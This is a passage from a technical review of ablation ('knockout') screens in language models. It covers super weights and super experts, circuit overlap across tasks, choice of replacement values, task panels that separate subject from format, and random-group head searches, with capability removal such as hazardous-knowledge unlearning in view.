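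In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether one text is enough to locate super weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts. They also zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing those had no measurable effect. This doesn't prove that the latter five models lack super weights, but it does show that a weight's size is a poor substitute for testing the effect of removing it.

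Even slightly changing super weights seems risky. Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and its score on a science test fell from 61% to the level of guessing. Retraining 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised the score to 64%. Most of the thousands of weights in the first experiment were large but not super weights, so the result applies to a broader group.

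### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models have a counterpart. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, recorded the largest output $a_{l,e}$ that each expert $e$ in each layer $l$ ever produced. They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}, \qquad l \in L$$

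To qualify, an expert must be in the top 0.5% by output, reach at least a tenth of the model's largest value, and belong to a layer in which massive activations form. Only three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B qualify, one in each of three consecutive early layers. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430. The next expert reached 63.5, below the threshold of 74.4. The third condition excludes some experts in the final layers that also produce extreme outputs but do not create massive activations and are less important.

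The router gives the super experts unusually high scores for the first token and sends it to them, and they build up its massive activations in steps. Disabling all three experts removed the massive activations and about 90% of the heads' attention to the sink. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the model then scored zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, down from 80% and 73%. On easier mathematics problems, it repeated itself until it reached its length limit.

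| What was zeroed or skipped | Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One super weight | Llama-7B | 70.1% | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights | Llama-7B | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| 3 super experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 70.2% | 55.0% |
| 3 random experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| 10 super experts | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 1.8% |
| 10 random experts | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 75.5% |

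The components in the table can be used as a reference set. The super weight and the super experts are known shared components, and the 7,000 other weights and the random experts can serve as known dispensable ones, at least for the tests in question.

The apparent severity of the damage depends heavily on the measure. Zeroing the super weights of OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet the model still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by giving the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if all of those probabilities are low, so a screen that used only multiple-choice tests would underrate this damage. In DeepSeek-R1, removing the super experts raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2 but cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 97.6% to 4%, a loss that a screen based only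 on perplexity would underrate.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some shared neurons have little effect on which answer a model ranks highest and mostly change the confidence of its predictions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) described two kinds in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. One kind, entropy neurons, works through the final normalisation. Each entropy neuron writes into the residual stream in a direction that hardly affects the scores of the possible next tokens directly. This lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks the rest of it, and all the scores shrink too.

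Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2. The model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which gives 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron halves both scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The preferred token is the same, but the model is less confident in it.

Knocking out a neuron that only rescales the scores cannot change the top answer, so a screen that records only accuracy would classify the neuron as dispensable. To detect its effect, the screen must also record the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

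The second kind, token frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is in general. This moves the model's output towards or away from a prediction based only on token frequency. Knocking out these neurons can therefore affect almost any text, though probably only mildly.

### Heads that copy from earlier text

Previous-token heads and induction heads work in pairs. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. At "Curie", a previous-token head records in that token's vector that "Marie" came just before it. At the second "Marie", an induction head attends to the token whose predecessor was "Marie", which is "Curie", and raises its score as the next token.

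Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones, partly because they can reuse what came before. Olsson and colleagues found that knocking out induction heads in small models without MLP blocks removed much of this advantage. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. *Interpretability in the Wild* found induction heads, and the previous-token heads they rely on, in the circuit that a small GPT-2 model uses to predict which of two people in a sentence receives something.

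These heads belong in a reference set less clearly than super weights do. Any task that involves repeating or looking up something in the prompt may need them, but a short factual question may not.

Four of the other candidates belong to one mechanism in the models studied, where super weights and super experts create massive activations, and these produce attention sinks. Knocking out any of the four is also catastrophic, so nearly any screen would detect them. A reference set made only of such components would overstate a screen's sensitivity to moderately important shared components. Adding the confidence neurons and copying heads would make the test harder, as would adding any heads found to be needed on many tasks when random groups are knocked out.

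### How much the circuits of different tasks overlap

Researchers found the machinery above by studying individual components that stood out. Li and Subramani started from tasks instead, extracting a circuit for each of six tasks and measuring how much the circuits had in common. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying the right name in a sentence, answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, answering easy science questions from a test called ARC, and answering hard ones from the same test. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with between 2.6 and 4 billion weights.

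For each task, they paired each of 1,000 examples with a corrupted version that had a different answer. They then estimated how much replacing each component's activation with its value from the corrupted version would change the probability of the correct answer. Their main method, EAP-IG, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over five points between the two inputs. This avoids running the model once for every component. The highest-scoring 10% of components form the circuit $C_i$ for example $i$, and the components that appear in at least half of these circuits form the task's circuit $S$.

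Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

High reuse means that the model relies on much the same components for every example. To test whether those components are particular to the task, Li and Subramani knocked out whole circuits and measured accuracy on 200 further examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they knock out task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

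$$\text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The table gives the results for EAP-IG and for a second attribution method, RelP, which computes the gradient differently.

| Parts in the circuit | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
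| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from example to example but not specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but not consistent. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of with zeros.

In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features did not combine the advantages of both, as they might have been expected to. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, far below the 91–100% for heads and MLP blocks. The specificity gap was about the same, at 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were much smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits.

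In the name task, knocking out the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, while knocking out each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary between examples. A developer who looked for a dangerous capability by keeping only the features that recur across test questions could likewise end up with features that represent the questions' format.

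### An exception, and the size of the knockouts

Addition was the exception among the circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For each task, Li and Subramani took only the components that appeared in every example's circuit. They then compared the tasks in pairs, separating the components shared by both circuits from those exclusive to one. For five of the six tasks, knocking out the shared components did the most damage, and knocking out a task's exclusive components hurt the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Knocking out the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic therefore has some components of its own even at this coarse level.

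Bair and colleagues found that knocking out five heads in Llama-3.1-8B damaged mathematics and little else. The near-zero average gap in Li and Subramani's experiment is compatible with that finding, because the two experiments removed very different amounts of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B it includes all 28. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will fail at almost anything, so knocking out such a circuit can't show whether any one head or block inside it is specific to addition. When Li and Subramani limited the circuit to the top 1% of components, it was specific to addition in most of the models.

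The gap above compares how knocking out different circuits affects the same task. To classify a single component, a researcher has to compare the damage its knockout does to the target task with the average damage it does to the others. This comparison can also mislead. Knocking out the three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning turned off lowered accuracy on school word problems by 47 points and on eight other tests by an average of 11. The specificity gap for mathematics is therefore 36 points, although these experts support nearly everything the model does. Accuracy probably falls more on multi-step problems because one mistake ruins the answer. On easy science questions it fell by less than 4 points, so a researcher who tested only those and the word problems would probably have mistaken the super experts for mathematics components.

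### Three explanations for the overlap

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, possibly because all six need the same computation. Li and Subramani found some support for this in where the three heads attend at the end of a prompt. One is a sink head, with 76% of its attention on the marker that opens the text. Another attends to what the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice tasks it favours the answer labels.

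As Li and Subramani report, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a common algorithm. A common algorithm is plausible here because both tasks involve picking an item out of a list. But circuits also overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. To show that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers need to compare them with unrelated tasks and exclude the components that every task needs.

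A single component may also perform unrelated functions. Two tasks that use different neurons in an MLP block will still appear to share the block. The neuron results support this explanation for much of the overlap. Apart from the two science tests, no two tasks had neuron circuits that overlapped by more than 19%, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either.

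Neurons and features share the residual stream. Turner and colleagues studied the effects of this sharing in a one-layer transformer that compresses 4,096 learned features into a stream only 256 numbers wide. One of the strongest direct connections from the token "IN" pushes the model to continue with "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection seems to be a by-product of the compression. The researchers could delete the least effective 70% of such connections with almost no effect on the model's predictions. Some links between functions in a network may therefore have no purpose, and a knockout that disturbs them might not do any harm.

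The third explanation is that the overlap comes from the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. In the Gemma models, some of the overlap is unavoidable because EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly that they fill most of a 24-component circuit, and any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22.

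But random error cannot account for the 17 shared components. Judging by the published circuit sizes, the six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B each contain roughly 16 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks. If the blocks in each circuit had been chosen at random, about three would appear in all six, but 14 do. Almost no heads would appear in all six by chance, but three do. A method that consistently overestimates the importance of certain blocks could still produce this result. Knocking out the 17 components one at a time, on many tasks, would help show whether the tasks depend on them. The case study recorded only where the three heads attend, and a sink head in particular may be dispensable.

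If unrelated functions merely occupy the same MLP block, a developer can avoid most of the damage by knocking out neurons or features instead of the whole block. If the tasks share a computation, targeting smaller parts won't separate them, so the developer has to leave that computation intact and look for something else that the target capability needs. Packing probably explains most of the overlap in MLP blocks, because the damage is much more specific at the level of neurons. The shared heads look more like common computation, although the evidence for them comes from one model and 16 prompts per task.

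### Essential to one trained network

Knocking out a component shows whether a trained network depends on it, but another network might do the same work without it. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
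|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate that can turn attention output down | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions with a long preceding text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra normalisation greatly reduced massive activations but left the sinks almost unchanged. Training only on predictions far into a text reduced the sinks but made the activations much larger. The gate, which adjusts each part of a head's output according to the current token's vector, nearly eliminated both. This supports the idea that sinks are a makeshift way to switch off a head, since a model with a gate for doing so hardly develops them.

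These results also limit what we can conclude from the earlier knockout. Removing massive activations from a trained model removes its attention sinks because that model learned to build its sinks from them. A model trained without large activations still forms sinks, but it learns another way to mark the first token.

Sun and colleagues conclude that either phenomenon can be suppressed without loss, but they judged this by perplexity. DeepSeek-R1 kept a fairly low perplexity after losing nearly all its mathematical ability, so the redesigned models may not reason as well as the originals even if their perplexity is as good.

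Other parts of the machinery also seem to be replaceable. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the one before it, which removed the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, then showed the sudden improvement in using earlier text that usually accompanies those heads. A substitute can sometimes be trained into a finished network too. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to one row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by a different route instead of relearning the deleted weight.

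A list of shared components applies only to the trained network it was made for, so a model trained separately needs its own list, even if it has the same architecture. The list does seem to stay valid after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same positions in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and Su and colleagues found the same for super experts. A developer could probably build the list once for a base model and use it for the versions derived from it, after rechecking a few of the knockouts.

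## Running a knockout screen on a language model

A knockout screen disables components of the model, measures the damage on many tasks and compares the results. Before starting, a researcher must decide which kind of component to disable, what to replace its output with, which tasks to test and how much damage to expect by chance. Each choice can change which components look specific to one capability.

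### Which parts to disable

The number of knockouts a screen needs depends on the kind of component. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 MLP blocks, 1,024 attention heads, about 459,000 neurons and 8 billion weights. Knocking out the heads one at a time takes about a million answers if each altered model gets 100 questions on each of ten tasks. Doing the same for every neuron takes about 459 million.

| Component | For | Against |
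|---|---|---|
| MLP block | There are very few of them | Nearly every task needs most of them |
| Attention head | Few enough to knock out one by one | Heads may hold little factual knowledge |
| Expert | The router shows which text uses it | It contains hundreds of neurons with different jobs |
| Neuron | Damage is much more specific to the task | Too many to test singly, and one alone rarely matters |
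| Learned feature | Often easy to describe | Requires a second network, which only approximates the first |
| Weight | The finest cut possible | Almost none has a measurable effect alone |

Heads are convenient to knock out because those in the same layer work in parallel, so the others keep working when one is off, as Kadem and Zheng point out. But heads are not always fully separate. In the models Bair and colleagues tested, groups of heads share the weights that determine what information they can look up, and the heads that matter for a task are sometimes in the same group.

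Screening experts also requires specifying whether the router can still select a removed expert. If it can't, the router sends the token to the next-best expert, which may do part of the removed expert's job. If it can, a token routed to the removed expert gets one fewer expert's output.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of circuits made of neurons with that of circuits made of learned features, which researchers have long preferred because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The test task was choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, and roughly as many learned features were needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because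 they used the outputs of an MLP block instead of the activations inside it. Switching to the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

Knocking out neurons also avoids some problems with features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, so its features miss part of that activity. It can also split one concept among several features, so knocking out one leaves the others in place.

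In an October 2026 essay that made a broader case for neurons, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, again counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single job.

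Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that first detect one thing and later also detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is the usual pattern, knocking out a neuron should mostly affect related subjects. A developer removing hazardous biology would then have reason to check for damage in ordinary biology first.

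Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported this case with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had unrelated roles.

Neurons can have clear functions and still be numerous. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and counted the neurons each had to keep for every token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons also looked selective largely because the router had already grouped similar tokens.

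In Part 1 of their November 2026 posts, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A screen that disabled one neuron at a time would therefore class most of them as dispensable. In Part 2, they select neurons by the passages that activate them and by what they add to the output. A screen could use the same information to group related neurons and knock out each group, but this is only a proposal.

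### What to put in place of the output

Disabling a component means replacing its output with another value, such as zero. The choice of value matters because later layers were trained on the component's usual outputs.

A component might output 11 when the answer to a question is "yes" and 9 when it is "no". Later layers add evidence from elsewhere in the network, which is always between −3 and 3, and answer "yes" if the total exceeds 10. On 100 questions, half of which have the answer "yes", the intact model gets 96 right. If a researcher replaces the component's output with its average, 10, the model relies on the other evidence alone and gets 90 right. If the researcher replaces it with zero, the total can never exceed 10, so the model answers "no" every time and gets 50 right. Zeroing therefore lowers the score by 46 points, although losing the component's information accounts for only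 6 of them.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the additional harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". They compare several replacements:

- **Zero:** set the output to 0.
- **Mean:** use the component's average output over a set of texts.
- **Resampling:** use its output on another, randomly chosen text.
- **Counterfactual:** use its output on a matching text that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
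- **Optimal constant:** use the fixed value that does the least harm.

The optimal constant for component $A$ is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction for text $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is the prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage. A random replacement amounts to a lottery over constants, and the average result of a lottery cannot beat its best ticket.

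Li and Janson tried these replacements in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting which person in a sentence receives something. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the apparent importance under zeroing was therefore spoofing. The ranking of components under zeroing had a correlation of 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

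Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can also mislead, because the mean may be a value the neuron hardly ever takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found neurons whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero, and proposed using the most common value instead. When they disabled a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with the most common value, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling from random or generated text left accuracy between 18% and 27%. The first three methods gave similar results because most of these neurons centre on zero.

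For a screen of many components, the mean is a reasonable default replacement for each component's output. Finding optimal constants takes a separate optimisation, and the best constant for one component can change when others are also missing. The mean should come from a broad mix of text, because a component's average over biology questions can still give later layers information that the subject is biology.

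Zeroing is still useful for detecting shared components that supply a constant. The massive activations on the first token hardly vary between texts, so a mean calculated separately for each position would preserve them. The block that writes them could then look dispensable, although deleting it would ruin the model. If zeroing a component does severe damage and holding it at its mean does little, the component probably supplies a constant of this kind. The choice made little difference for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where Bair and colleagues found that zeroing lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and using the mean lowered it by 36.3, with the same small loss on general tests.

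### Tasks that separate subject from format

The tasks need to vary question subject and format separately, or a head that handles multiple-choice questions will look like a knowledge head. Two heads from the study by Bair and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their labels give the layer, then the head, both counted from zero.

| Test | What the model has to do | L0H14 in Llama-3.2-3B | L1H31 in Llama-3.1-8B |
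|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Pick a lettered option | −41.1 | +0.1 |
| MMLU | Pick a lettered option | −36.7 | −0.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | Give the right answer text the highest probability | +0.4 | −32.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Give the right ending the highest probability | −1.5 | −47.8 |
| GSM8K | Write out a solution | −1.3 | −77.2 |

The formats are those of the standard versions of these tests. Bair and colleagues describe L0H14 as a head for knowledge-based multiple-choice questions. But ARC Challenge also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its score did not fall. The head therefore seems more likely to deal with lettered options than with knowledge. L1H31 shows the reverse pattern. It would look dispensable if tested only on WMDP and MMLU, but removing it also reduced accuracy on simple arithmetic from 85.3% to zero.

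One remedy, so far only a proposal, is to test every subject in every format. Hazardous biology, ordinary biology and history could each have lettered questions, questions with short written answers and requests for an explanation. If $D_{s,f}(c)$ is the damage from knocking out component $c$ on subject $s$ in format $f$, its effect on the target subject $t$ is

$$G_t(c) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \Big[D_{t,f}(c) - \text{average of } D_{s,f}(c) \text{ over } s \neq t\Big]$$

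where $F$ is the number of formats. This is the specificity gap, calculated within each format and then averaged. A head that costs 30 points on all lettered questions and nothing elsewhere gets a gap of 0, because the damage cancels within the lettered format. A component that costs 20 points on hazardous biology in every format, and 2 points on everything else, gets a gap of 18.

Bair and colleagues ran a smaller version of this check, measuring the same skill with two tests. Knocking out the five heads they found with GSM8K word problems also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Knocking out five heads found with plain arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Heads whose removal lowers both scores are probably used for mathematics rather than for reading word problems.

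The panel needs tasks close to the target as well as distant ones. If neurons tend to take on tasks related to the ones they already perform, a panel without ordinary biology would miss the most likely damage from removing hazardous biology. Distant tasks such as programming and rhyming help identify shared components.

### What counts as unusual damage

Removing any part of a network is likely to do some harm. To measure how much is normal, Li and Subramani knocked out random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as each circuit, drawn from components outside it. They defined the necessity of a set $S$ as

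$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{Acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{Acc}(\text{intact})}$$

Necessity is 0.5 if the model scores 80% intact, 76% with a random set removed, and 36% with $S$ removed. In the experiments, necessity was clearly positive for most tasks but low for logical expressions. For that task, mostly the same components recurred across examples, but removing them lowered the score only slightly more than removing a random set did.

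The random set has to match the circuit in type as well as size because removing an MLP block usually does more harm than removing a head. Matching the layers would also be sensible, since the heads with the broadest effects tend to lie in the first two. Matching requires enough components outside the circuit, and a circuit with 24 of a model's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two for the comparison.

Bair and colleagues knocked out five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K scores fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, while MMLU scores fell by 0.2. A 6-point loss in mathematics could therefore come from knocking out random heads, so only a much larger loss, such as 40 points, is evidence of a mathematics head.

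The more components a screen tests, the larger its biggest chance effect is likely to be. If knocking out a harmless head changes 10 of 100 answers, each as likely to become right as wrong, the score typically moves by about 3 points. But among 1,024 such heads, the largest drop would be about 10 points. Retesting on new questions would remove most of this false effect, because the same head is unlikely to show such a large drop twice.

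The questions used to choose components should be separate from those used to report the damage. Li and Subramani kept them separate. Bair and colleagues searched with 100 questions and reported results on the full test sets. This reduces the bias from reusing questions but may not remove it if the search questions are part of those sets.

Repeating the search with other random seeds shows whether the result depends on luck. In Qwen2.5-14B, knocking out the five heads selected for swearing reduced swearing by 32.6% on average, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 30.2, so some searches must have missed the important heads almost entirely.

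*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for such controls. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. A researcher can run a similar check on a knockout screen by shuffling the scores among the knockouts and repeating the analysis to see how large a false signal can be.

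### Single knockouts and gradient estimates

The most direct method is to knock out one component at a time. This measures the damage from removing each component without assuming anything about the others. Kadem and Zheng describe an early study that did this for all 144 attention heads in BERT and found that most contributed little. The method is practical for a thousand heads but not for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

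Gradient methods such as EAP-IG estimate the effects of all components at once. They multiply the change in a component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which a score $m$ responds to small changes in that activation:

$$\text{effect of replacing } a \text{ with } a' \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The approximation fails when the score does not change at a steady rate. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, a slight change in one activation barely affects that probability, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the component completely might reduce the probability to 10%. EAP-IG reduces this error by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points.

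RelP, the other method Li and Subramani used, replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it calculates the gradient. Arora and colleagues found that RelP gave better results than integrated gradients in almost all their tests and needed one backward calculation instead of ten. They then evaluated the selected neurons in the unaltered model.

The estimates still depend heavily on the method. In Li and Subramani's study, the component scores from RelP and EAP-IG on the same examples had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Gradients are therefore better for shortlisting components than for deciding which ones to remove, and every component on the shortlist needs a real knockout.

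### Knocking out random groups

Bair and colleagues found a way to test 1,024 heads with as few as 100 evaluations. In each evaluation, they disable a different random group of heads and run the altered model through the chosen questions. They then work out which heads account for the losses in performance. The idea comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are close to zero.

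They record the runs in a measurement matrix $\Phi$ with $M$ rows, one for each run, and $N$ columns, one for each head. An entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is off in run $i$ and 0 if it is on. The vector $y$ holds the score from each run, and $x$ holds the unknown effect of losing each head. The model of the data is

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta_0$ is the score with no heads missing and $\varepsilon$ is everything the model fails to explain.

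There are far more unknown effects than runs, so many different values of $x$ would fit. Lasso regression chooses among them by penalising nonzero effects:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the effects fit the scores. The second adds up the absolute values of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. Bair and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and chose the five heads with the most negative effects.

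The GSM8K screen on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 runs with about 20 heads off in each, so each head was off about twice. Suppose head L16H21 is off in two runs and both score badly. Most of the other heads off in those runs are also off in another run that scores normally. Attributing both low scores to L16H21 then requires fewer nonzero effects than attributing each to a different head.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions:

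- **Sparsity:** only a few heads matter much for the task. In theory, the number of runs then has to grow only in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the number of important heads.
- **Additivity:** the damage from losing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from losing each one. The method treats any interaction between heads as noise, so it can overlook heads that back each other up.

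The choice of groups matters too. Purely random groups switch off some heads much more often than others, so Bair and colleagues also tried a balanced design that switches off every head about equally often. They compared both designs against a greedy search, which tests every head, permanently removes the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeats until it has removed five. That takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. A faster version tests every head once and picks the five whose loss does the most damage.

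| Search in Llama-3.1-8B | Evaluations | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −20.0 | −59.3 |
| Every head once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −17.0 | −43.4 |
| Random groups | 100–200 | −39.5 | −9.4 | −28.3 |
| Balanced random groups | 100–200 | −48.4 | −16.0 | −34.5 |

For mathematics and programming, balanced groups nearly matched the search of every head, but they did worse for rhyming. The 48.4 points come from a single search. Over three seeds, the average loss was 40.6 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on general tests. In the six Llama and Qwen models tested, the average loss on GSM8K ranged from 23 to 61 points, and removing mathematics heads never lowered general scores by more than 1.3 points.

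The method saves fewer evaluations if a researcher has to tune it first. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads turned off. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. Using the first 100 and 200 runs of each 300-run search as the shorter searches would lower this to 900. Most of the benefit therefore depends on finding settings that work for many tasks or on searching much larger models.

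### Which of the five heads can be trusted

The method is good at finding the one or two most important heads but poor at finding the rest. Bair and colleagues compared its lists for GSM8K with a ranking made by testing every head once. They measured recall, the share of the top heads in that ranking that the method also found.

| Evaluations | Recall of top 2 | Recall of top 5 | Recall of top 10 |
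|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% |

The figures are low partly because only two heads matter much. L16H21 and L15H13 alone account for a 35% drop on GSM8K. Earlier research on how Llama-3.1-8B does arithmetic had found the same two, with L16H21 attending mostly to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Swearing depends even more on a single head. Knocking out L11H2 reduced the number of swear words by 82%, and knocking out four more heads raised that only to 85%.

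The remaining heads on a list of five may be there by chance. For programming, the greedy search and the search that tests every head once have only one head in common among their top five, L24H31. A developer who deleted all five would probably remove several heads unrelated to the capability. The developer should therefore knock out each head on the list by itself and test the model on the whole panel with new questions.

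These single knockouts also identify heads that serve many tasks, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. The search often selects them because losing one damages almost any target task. Bair and colleagues report 12 in five models, most of them in the first or second layer. One is L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose removal broadly damaged mathematics and programming, as the opening section described. Without it, the model gave extremely low probabilities to all the options in multiple-choice tests. Another, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens the text, so it may help to form attention sinks.

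Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from their lists before measuring how specific the remaining heads were, so the small general losses apply only to those remaining heads. Universal heads can also distort the search. With 2% of heads off in each run, about six of every 100 runs will lack at least one of the model's three universal heads. Those runs score very badly, and part of the drop can be wrongly attributed to other heads that were off in the same runs. Identifying the universal heads first and leaving them on in all later runs would probably help.

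Searching heads worked much less well for hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads selected for each WMDP subject lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. None of the search methods produced a large drop. In the smaller models, removing certain heads did reduce WMDP accuracy to chance, but these were the heads used to answer lettered multiple-choice questions. Heads seem to be a good unit for finding skills such as arithmetic, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous facts probably has to search neurons or experts instead.

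### Why circuits can overlap when single heads are specific

Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific, while the heads that Bair and colleagues found were highly specific. The size of the knockouts is only one reason for this contrast. The two teams also differed in what they selected and how they selected it. A difference between models cannot explain the contrast, because both studies included Llama-3.2-3B.

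| | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
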